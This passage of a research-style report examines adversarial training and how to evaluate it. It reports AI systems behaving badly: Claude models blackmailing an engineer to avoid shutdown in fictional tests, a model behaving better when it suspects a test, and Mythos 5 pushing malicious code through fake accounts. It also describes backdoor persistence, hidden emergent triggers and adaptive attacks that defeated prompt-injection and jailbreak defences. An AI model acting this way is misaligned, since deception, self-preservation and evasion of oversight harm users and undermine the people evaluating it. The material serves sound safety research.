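Some of this contradicts the original paper. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor less durable, whereas Hubinger's team found that it made the backdoor more durable. This may be because the original distilled models apparently saw more repetitions of the phrase than the undistilled ones, while the replication used the same range for both. The most durable backdoor was in a small model, but the replication team calls this weak evidence about size, and other replications on small models suggest the opposite. The team also tested three sleeper agents trained by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all of them with little loss of ability.

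Pirate training probably works because the new style carries over to every input, including tagged ones, and displaces the phrase. But the backdoor came back when the team trained the models to speak normally again. "Gone" in the table therefore means that the phrase stopped appearing, though the backdoor could still be in the weights.

In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. The team could not predict or prevent this. A developer who stopped to test while the backdoor was absent would conclude that the training had worked. The team saw it return only because they knew the tag and could keep checking.

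The successful runs also needed unusually high learning rates, and they reduced the models' general abilities by what the team calls a fairly substantial amount. The team expects pirate training to stop the backdoors in the original Claude models too, but has not tested this. It mainly concludes that planting a backdoor that survives later training may be harder than the original paper suggests.

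### Triggers that nobody chose

A person picked the trigger in these experiments, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that triggers can also arise as a by-product of training. It builds on emergent misalignment, an effect in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, also misbehaves in unrelated conversations. Two proposed remedies are to dilute the bad examples with good ones and to train on good examples afterwards.

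Both remedies seemed to work on standard questions. When insecure code made up 90% or less of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. Dubiński and colleagues then asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as Python strings, which resemble the coding data. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, the rates rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

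Another experiment mixed harmless recipes with fish recipes that contained poison. With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When a question about being bored on a road trip was changed to ask about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

Training on good examples afterwards did not solve the problem either. Models trained on insecure code still misbehaved when a prompt contained code-related cues, even after further training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

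A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the bad examples an instruction that makes the behaviour acceptable in that context. The instruction then triggered the behaviour, and so did harmless instructions of similar form, including some with the opposite meaning.

None of these remedies is adversarial training. The experiments are small, and the researchers supplied the bad examples deliberately. Still, the experiments partly address the objection to Sleeper Agents, because nobody taught the models to wait for a cue or to hide anything. The remedies also lowered the rate of misbehaviour when the cue was present, but a developer who used only the standard questions would not know that any misbehaviour remained.

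### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic had an easier version of the problem because it knew some situations in which its models misbehaved. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model did not misbehave. They call this training on the evaluation distribution, not adversarial training, but it closely resembles training on a fixed attack set.

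They compared this with training on advice, where the user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only has to give a thoughtful answer. The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
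| Test-like scenarios, good actions with ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two rows are equally good on these tests but differ on an automated audit that looks for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audit measures, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the test-like scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the test-like scenarios.

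Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. The test had been useful because it sampled a wider problem. After the model was trained on similar cases, a good score gave little evidence about the rest of the problem.

The quality of the answers mattered at least as much as their subject, so the difference between the advice and the test does not by itself explain why the advice worked. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should think and act. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the original 22%.

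In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, though this material was not about blackmail. In a further experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Most of these experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits cannot rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

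### When the model suspects a test

The comparisons above assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Let q be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, a its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and b its rate when it does not. The developer measures

$$m = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

but mostly wants to know b. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 30% of the time otherwise. If it suspects 20% of the tests before training, the measured rate is 24%. If training raises its suspicion to 90% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 3%. The training looks like a large success, but b is still 30%.

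The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), reporting on the same research, adds that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored.

Suspicion matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for this by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge linked a concrete choice the model made to signs that it was treating the situation as a test, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of what the model would have chosen without those suspicions. Without that estimate, nobody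 can calculate b from the published results.

Schoen and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, studied the effect directly when they tested a method for reducing models' covert actions, which they called anti-scheming training rather than adversarial training. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* reports their finding that a model's reasoning about being evaluated caused it to take fewer covert actions. Part of any improvement measured after such training could therefore come from the model recognizing more tests.

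An informal experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how large the distortion can be. peralice gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
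| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the line announcing the test, the newer model cheated 23 percentage points less often than the older one. With it, the difference was 46 points, so the announcement doubled the apparent improvement. The experiment used one task and took only a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Even the 23-point figure may overstate the real improvement, because a model can behave as if it is being tested without any announcement.

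Suspicion can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would in use. Gravity7 cites work by Google DeepMind researchers in which Gemini models recognized that a scenario was artificial and did not reliably behave better. When they took it for a puzzle or a hacking exercise, they acted unethically more often. In the formula, a is then larger than b, so a developer can't correct for suspicion by assuming that every test result is too good.

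AISI faced this uncertainty when it tested whether Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research. Neither model tried to do so spontaneously, but AISI could not rule out that awareness of the evaluation had changed their behaviour. Later in 2026, during another AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted by a real software developer. Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of being tested.

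In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. When they reran the incident in simulation, the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

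## Testing a trained model with a new adversary

When adversarial training ends with a low loss, either the model is robust or the adversary searched badly. To find out which, a developer has to freeze the model and set a new adversary against it. With the weights fixed at θ*, only the inner maximization is left, and any attack a puts a lower limit on the worst case:

$$L(\theta^*, a) \;\le\; \max_{a' \in A} L(\theta^*, a')$$

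A stronger attack raises this limit, but no attack can show that the limit has reached the maximum. The training adversary usually gives a limit that is too low, because the model has already learned to resist that adversary.

### The test

The same six steps suit all four methods:

1. Freeze the model, together with any filters or other defences around it.
2. Train or optimize a new adversary against it from scratch.
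3. Add kinds of attack that training did not use.
4. Raise the adversary's budget until the model fails. If it never does, suspect the test.
5. Ask people to attack it as well.
6. Measure ordinary performance on the same frozen model.

| Method | New adversary | What to raise in step 4 | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on worst-case inputs | A new search for harmful changes, including one that ignores gradients | The size of the change, ε | Accuracy on unaltered images |
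| Removing a protected attribute | A new classifier that learns from the frozen outputs or representation | The classifier's size and training data | Accuracy on the main task, for each group |
| Red-team fine-tuning | A search, an attacking model or people who did not supply the training attacks | The number of attempts | Tasks completed and harmless requests refused |
| Latent adversarial training | A new search for prompts | The number of attempts | Tasks completed and harmless requests refused |

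In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment on tweets, a new classifier reached 56% accuracy, compared with 49% for the training adversary. In such cases, step 4 needs a control to check that the new classifier can recover the attribute from the original data. If it can't, its failure on the cleaned data isn't evidence that the attribute was removed.

After latent adversarial training, a developer could also search for new activation perturbations, but the evidence that matters comes from testing the model on prompts and on other failures held out of training, such as planted backdoors.

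### Defences that hid their gradients

Early research on image classifiers showed that a weak test can be misleading. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences had no certified guarantees, but their developers argued that they withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless for finding the model's errors but left those errors in place.

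Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But moving a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 changes its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, which may change the classifier's output. Other defences obscured the gradient with random transformations of the image or very long calculations.

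Once Athalye and colleagues had allowed for these effects, accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% on six of the seven defences and to 55% on the other. Their attacks stayed within the limits that each defence's developers had set. The training method of Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine defences, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for it.

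One of the broken defences also used adversarial training. It recoded pixel values so that ordinary gradients didn't exist, and its developers trained the network against a search adapted to the recoded values. They reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, well below what the same kind of training achieves without the recoding. Because the training adversary was weak, the network had learned little about resisting stronger attacks.

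They listed five signs that a test has run into hidden gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step one.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds errors that the gradient search missed.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Researchers then began treating the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the list of signs doesn't cover every case, so passing it doesn't prove that a defence is sound.

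### AutoAttack as a minimum

A researcher who tests a defence has to choose the attack's step size, loss function and number of steps, and a poor choice makes the defence look strong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) removes most of these choices with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximize different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients.

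An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, because different attacks can succeed on different images. On one CIFAR-10 model with a reported accuracy of 52.4%, the attacks left accuracies of 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% when run separately, and 18.5% when combined.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that involved no randomness. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the developers had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One MNIST model's accuracy fell from 64% to zero. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues lost only 3 points, from 47.0% to 44.0%. The models that held up best on CIFAR-10 all used variations of its training method.

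Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack in 2020 as the minimal test for a new defence. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as still the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard, but a defence can pass it and still be weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences that their developers had already tried to break with attacks tailored to each design. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and the researchers concluded that nobody could automate such attacks.

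A later case shows how large the error can be. A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the answers from several layers. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced that to 10.9% with attacks designed specifically for this defence, within the same budget of 8/255.

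They also tested the developers' own attack. They rebuilt the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have a misclassified neighbour within the budget, then ran the attack on it. A sound attack would have found such a neighbour every time, but this one succeeded only 60% of the time. Developers could run this kind of check before trusting any result.

A faulty attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is. In the first version of their report, a programming error let the changes to images grow to ten times the permitted size, which exaggerated the defence's weakness. The defence's developer found the error. The corrected procedure saves each altered image and uses a separate program to check it against the original defence.

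### Twelve language-model defences

Research on language models repeated much of this history. Developers commonly tested defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose searches that used little compute. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences more severely in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an automated search and a contest with over 500 human participants, and chose for each defence the attack they thought most likely to work.

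| Defence | Approach | Success of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Fine-tunes the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Fine-tunes the model against prompt injections | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Fine-tunes the model against prompt injections | 96% |
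| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test instruction | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Meta SecAlign's was 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks. Nasr and colleagues followed each developer's test procedure where they could, so the rates they measured can't be used to rank the defences. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had succeeded only by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

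### Precomputed attacks and robust optimization

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign come closest to red-team fine-tuning. Nasr and colleagues explain the failure of these three methods with a lesson from image classifiers, which is that training on precomputed or weak attacks doesn't generalize and fails quickly against an attacker who adapts. They say the only adversarial training that has given meaningful robustness is robust optimization, where the search for attacks runs inside the training loop. They add that this robustness covers only the space of attacks searched during training.

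Training against an adversary that responds to the model protects it only against attacks that adversary can find. Data Sentinel, one of the 12, is an example. Its developers trained the detector this way, with a min-max objective, and reported that it missed almost no attacks, but a new attacker bypassed it every time.

For language models, the preference for robust optimization rests partly on analogy, because no two of the 12 defences differ only in whether the attacks were fixed. OpenAI's smaller experiments and the self-play experiment of Liu and colleagues came closer to testing that difference alone, and both favoured training against an attacker that kept learning.

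*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on jailbreaks, adds to the case against relying on a fixed set. The researchers ran 13 published attacks against five defences and measured the proportion by which each defence cut each attack's success rate. For Circuit Breakers, the reduction ranged across the attacks from 23% to 97% on one Mistral model and from 24% to 100% on Llama 3. A developer who tested with only one of the 13 could therefore have reported very different figures depending on which one they chose.

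They found that newer models generally did better, but not against every attack. One attack that succeeded on 95% of requests to GPT-3.5 never succeeded against OpenAI's o1-mini and succeeded on 5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A different attack succeeded 68.5% of the time against o1-mini and 79.5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These two models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a model can fully resist one strong attack and still be vulnerable to another.

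Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, retrained a detector that screens web pages for injected instructions. Before retraining, the agent carried out the attacker's goal on their attack pages in 91.5% of runs when it saw only screenshots and 87.0% when it could also read the page's elements. Retraining the detector on these pages brought both rates to zero, but raised the false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups from 1.1% to 38.9% and 76.7%.

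Without the sixth step of the test, this would look like a complete success. The second step is missing too. The starting rates are for the benchmark's fixed pages, so we can't infer from the zeros how the retrained detector would do against a new search.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers use "adaptive" to describe two independent properties of an attack. Athalye and colleagues mean that the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack after the defence is fully specified. Others mean that the attack queries the model and adjusts based on its outputs.

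AutoAttack refines its changes to an input against the network being tested, but it follows the same procedure for every defence. Ensemble Everything Everywhere passed AutoAttack for that reason, and failed once people had studied the defence's design. The searches that tested PIPETTE, the defence against prompt injection, also refined their attempts without information about how it worked.

Attacks on MELON give a rough measure of how much it helps an attacker to know how a defence works. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time when it could only query the system, and 95% of the time when the attacking model also knew how MELON worked.

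Zhang, Zhong and colleagues gave their attacker both advantages. It received a description of each defence and could revise a page over up to ten rounds. Its success rate averaged about 92% across 10 defences for agents that see only screenshots and 11 defences for agents that also read page elements. Most of these defences had barely reduced the success of the fixed pages either, so the average is less informative than it looks. The clearest evidence comes from SnapGuard, a detector that had appeared to work. Adaptation raised the attacker's success rate against it from 24.3% to 78.3% for screenshot-only agents and from 15.9% to 80.6% for agents that also read page elements.

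AI agents can now do some of the attacker's research. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that one language-model agent could break 13% of real image defences by itself, and a stronger model could break 21%. *Claudini* (2026) reported giving coding agents a library of more than 30 attack algorithms and letting them write and test new ones. The best new algorithm succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. The attack only had to make the model print a particular word, and the attacker needed full access to the weights.

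*Claudini* proposes such automated research as the minimum standard for testing a defence. It only partly answers the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The agents developed the winning algorithm on unrelated models, so it is a better general search method, not one designed around Meta SecAlign. The agents also relied heavily on earlier human work and did much worse without the library.

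### Human testers and unreliable judges

Automated searches break image classifiers far more effectively than people can, but people were still better at breaking language models when Nasr and colleagues ran their contest. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Hundreds of people could try each defence in different ways, so the efforts weren't equal, but the result shows that the search missed weaknesses that people could find.

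The fourth step is also harder with language models. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with another picture, so an unlimited attack that fails must be faulty. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* points out that text offers no such check. Automated attacks often have success rates well below 100% even on models with no added defence, so an attack may fail only because its search is weak. Running the same attack on the undefended model first is a partial substitute. If it seldom works there, its failure against the defended model is weak evidence that the defence works.

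An unreliable judge can make similar models look different. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) first scored responses by searching for stock refusal phrases. Attacks appeared to succeed 16.8% of the time against Llama 3 and 40.8% against Llama 3.1. When a language model judged the content instead, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

Much of the gap came from punctuation. The phrase list contained straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly ones, which made up at least 49 of Llama 3.1's 250 responses. Reclassifying those alone would lower its rate from 40.8% to 21.2%. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked their second judge against human labels either.

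### Repeated attempts and zero counts

GPT-Red's direct injections had a 0.05% success rate against GPT-5.6. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success. An attacker would need about 1,400 attempts for a 50% chance and about 6,000 for a 95% chance.

Real attempts are not independent, so assuming independence can overestimate or underestimate the risk. Suppose a test covers 100 scenarios. The attack never works in 99 of them and works 5% of the time in the last, so the average is again 0.05%. An attacker assigned one scenario at random has at most a 1% chance of success, however often it tries. An attacker that knows the weak scenario has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

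Data from Xu and colleagues show this kind of clustering. They tried each of 13 attacks ten times on each of 12 questions and published the standard deviation of the outcomes. It was zero for 88 of the 156 combinations of attack and question, which means that all ten attempts succeeded or all ten failed. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, this would happen in about one in 500 combinations. Some attacks nearly always work or nearly always fail, which explains part of the pattern, but the question clearly matters too.

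A developer who sees no successes at all still can't conclude that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 1,000 trials produce no successes, the true success rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%. To support a claim that the rate is 0.05% or less, a developer would need about 6,000 trials without a success.

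Clustering weakens the claim further. If 1,000 attempts cover only ten questions, and every attempt on a question has the same outcome, the developer effectively has ten trials and the upper limit is 26%.

The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. Running ten times as many attacks from the same fixed benchmark would have measured Meta SecAlign's 2% more precisely, but it would not have revealed the 96%.

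### Whether an unlimited attacker is a fair standard

Athalye and colleagues reject tests that artificially limit the attacker's computing power. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues take the same view for language models, and want to know whether a defence works at all rather than how much effort it takes to break. They accept that security can rest on computation, as it does in cryptography, but only when an attack would need more computation than current technology can deliver, which excludes defences that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors.

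A practical reason for this severity is that an attacker may need to run the search only once. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues took pages that had successfully attacked one agent and tried them unchanged on two others with the same defences. The average success rate ranged from 83.9% to 94.7%, depending on the agent and what it could see. A limit on queries to the second agent would not have stopped these attacks.

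By contrast, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* treats unconstrained attackers as a way to check the test rather than a realistic threat, and argues that the threat model should state computing effort. The operator of a deployed system can limit queries, close accounts and keep the weights secret. A defence that makes attacks take many times more effort can therefore prevent real harm, even if an unlimited attacker would beat it. Nasr and colleagues themselves accept that detectors are worth using because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

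The two standards suit different claims. Calling a model robust without qualification implies that it withstands attackers who know the defence and can search for a long time, so the model should be tested against such attackers. If the claim is only that a product is harder to attack, the test can use a limited budget, provided that it is realistic. For jailbreaks, a realistic budget might be the number of attempts an account can make before the operator closes it. For prompt injections, a small budget per agent would be misleading, because the attacker needs no account and can plant the same text where thousands of agents will read it.

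In debiasing, how large the new adversary should be and how much data it should be trained on depend on who will use the output. A company that releases a representation should assume that others will train larger classifiers on it, and with more data, than the company did.

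## Claims that promised more than the training gave

Claims about adversarial training can go beyond their evidence for different reasons. People may take results for one method as support for another with the same name. Researchers may extend a sound result to a problem they did not test, as Sheshadri and colleagues did when they suggested that LAT solves the sleeper-agent problem. Or the test may be too easy, as it was for the language-model defences that looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks but failed against adaptive ones. The shared name can be blamed only where there is evidence that somebody confused two methods, and most of the documented cases contain none.

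### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In August 2021, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, set out to build a story-writing system that would never describe anyone getting injured. *Redwood Research's current project*, the project plan, explains that a future AI system might be capable of something it must never do, such as deceiving its creators, and that people might recognize that behaviour only slowly and at great expense. Redwood wanted to practise turning slow human judgement into a fast filter that almost never fails. The plan doesn't specify how reliable the filter must be, but suggests a standard high enough that the team would have to invent something to meet it. Once the team knew of no unsafe outputs, it planned to offer a bounty to anyone who could produce one.

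*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports results for a system meant to continue stories without describing injuries. A language model trained on fan fiction generates a fourth sentence from three sentences of a story. A classifier with 304 million parameters scores the new sentence for injury, and the system generates more candidates until one scores low enough. No formula defines an injury, so contractors labelled the examples. Under the labelling rules, damage to skeletons and robots did not count as injury, and the labellers had to ask how to treat vampires and the Terminator.

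The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets of stories. Three adversaries then attacked it in turn:

- Contractors wrote snippets by hand that described an injury but scored below 0.05. They produced 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' snippets, and the team kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier had accepted.
- Contractors rewrote injurious snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and offered replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

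The team retrained the classifier after each round and also updated the target once during the first round and once during the third. The project therefore falls somewhere between training on a fixed attack set and training with the attacker in the loop.

The team also asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered completions, and chose the strictest filter threshold that left quality almost unchanged. The resulting filter rejected anything with an injury score above about 0.002, including around a quarter of all harmless snippets. According to the first version of the paper, this cut the rate of injurious completions from 2.4% to 0.003% before any adversarial training. After adversarial training, the rate was 0.002%.

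| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in random snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The test in the first row used 100,033 snippets, but it could hardly have shown an improvement. The 95% interval for a count of two is about 0.2 to 7.2, which is too wide to distinguish the two classifiers. The last two rows do show a gain, since attackers needed about twice as long to beat the filter, but a contractor with half an hour could still usually do it.

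The tool also did less than Redwood first thought. The first version of the paper said, based on an informal experiment, that the tool made contractors ten times as productive. Redwood's announcement compared the cost of finding a failure with the tool (about $8) to the cost of finding one by labelling random samples (about $10,000). A reader objected that the proper comparison was with contractors who lacked the tool. Redwood then ran that comparison and found that the tool made contractors 1.5 times as fast against the first classifier and 1.7 times as fast against the last, as the times in the table show.

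### Redwood's second assessment

Redwood later wrote that the tone of its announcement had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression, and it added a notice to the original. Adversarial training had neither reduced the failure rate on random samples nor removed the worst failures. In about 40 minutes with the tool, one team member wrote a completion in which a character's eyes explode and the character dies instantly. The classifier gave it an injury score of 0.10%, low enough to pass.

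The team offered several explanations. It had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a throat-slitting that a character only hints at. As a result, the classifier never trained on the most blatant cases. The team had also updated the target classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so the contractors could repeat a trick that worked. The classifier was also too small to learn much from a few thousand examples. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it accepted more than 99% of the held-out rewrites, although people had labelled most such rewrites injurious.

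Redwood also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the attacks. If so, the doubled attack times overstate how much better it became at recognizing injuries.

The team did not think the project showed that adversarial training fails, since better choices during training might have given a better result. It also noted that the classifier mostly failed because it misunderstood the text, whereas the deceptive systems the team worried about would understand the harm and cause it on purpose. A larger classifier would probably have scored better without showing much about deception.

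Nothing suggests that the shared name caused the overstatement. The impressive percentage came from a strict threshold and a test on random stories, and the attacks were too mild to support a goal of zero failures. One reader reported expecting "adversarial examples" to mean small changes to an input and taking a while to accept that Redwood's were whole passages of text, but this confusion was about the kind of attack, not how well the defence worked.

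### Whether norm-bounded research helps AI safety

Redwood let its attackers write anything, whereas most earlier research on adversarial training limited each change to a small ε. Researchers disagree about whether that earlier research helped AI safety.

One alignment researcher complained of whole rooms of conference posters on variations of ε-bounded attacks and training. Nearly all were presented as contributions to safety or alignment, but the researcher thought few of them were. The researcher accepted that adversarial training belongs in a broad toolkit, but gave several reasons why it is not a good path to aligned AI. Training against visible errors makes a model more capable and leaves only the errors that nobody can see. It often takes a lot of computation, which discourages developers who face competition. Robustness to one kind of attack gives little protection against others.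 The researcher also conjectured that training may create new weaknesses while it removes old ones.

Other researchers defend adversarial training by separating the reasons for using it, because each reason calls for a different adversary:

- An image classifier may rely on a faint pattern that the camera or the software left in every training photograph of a dog. An ε-bounded adversary can disrupt the pattern and leave the dog intact, so training teaches the classifier to ignore the pattern. The errors it finds are useful even if they would do no harm.
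- A driving system may fail to recognize an oncoming car. Here the adversary should look for the failures that would do the most damage.
- A deceptive model may be waiting for a chance to misbehave. The adversary has to convince the model that the chance has come, and altering a few pixels will not do that.

This argument supports ε-bounded training mainly for the first purpose. Even there, Kaufmann and colleagues measured only small gains against held-out attacks, which supports the critic's point about transfer. Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on clean images, so the charge that it mainly adds capability fits them badly.

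Research on norm-bounded robustness also has a more modest justification. If Carlini and colleagues are right that a model without this robustness will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks, a norm-bounded test is an easy way to reject a bad defence, though passing it is only weak evidence of alignment.

If the critic described the posters fairly, the posters overstated their results by applying findings about small changes to attackers who face no such limit. The word "robust" may have made this easier, but the critic identified none of the posters, so nobody can check whether the word misled anyone.

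### Accuracy gaps between classes

Research on small changes to images also uses "fairness" in a sense unrelated to protected attributes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against L∞ changes of 8/255 and compared its errors by class. The dataset has the same number of images in each class, so no class was rare.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
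|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on clean images, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Errors on clean images, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Errors under attack, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

Adversarial training raised the error rate by far more percentage points for images of cats than for images of cars, but it roughly tripled both rates. The wider gap might therefore be only a side effect of lower overall accuracy, a possibility that Xu and colleagues raise themselves.

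They answer with a proof about two classes, one more spread out than the other. To illustrate, suppose each example is a single number. Class A has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and class B has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The classifier assigns every number below some boundary to class A. The adversary can shift each number by up to 0.5.

| How the developer chooses the boundary | Boundary | Errors, class A | Errors, class B | Average | Average under attack |
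|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% | 15.1% |
| Fewest errors under attack | −0.08 | 2.8% | 14.9% | 8.8% | 14.6% |
| Equal errors | −0.67 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 17.1% |

The attack moves each class 0.5 closer to the boundary, and the best boundary for the shifted classes lies nearer to class B. Moving the boundary there barely changes the average error on unaltered numbers, but it widens the gap between the two classes' error rates from 7 points to 12. Lower overall accuracy therefore isn't the only possible cause of a gap.

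Other experiments also found this gap. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found differences between classes across many datasets, architectures and training settings. Adversarial training seemed to make these differences worse, and the paper attributes them partly to classes that have similar features. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* reports that training with a larger perturbation budget widens the differences in accuracy under attack.

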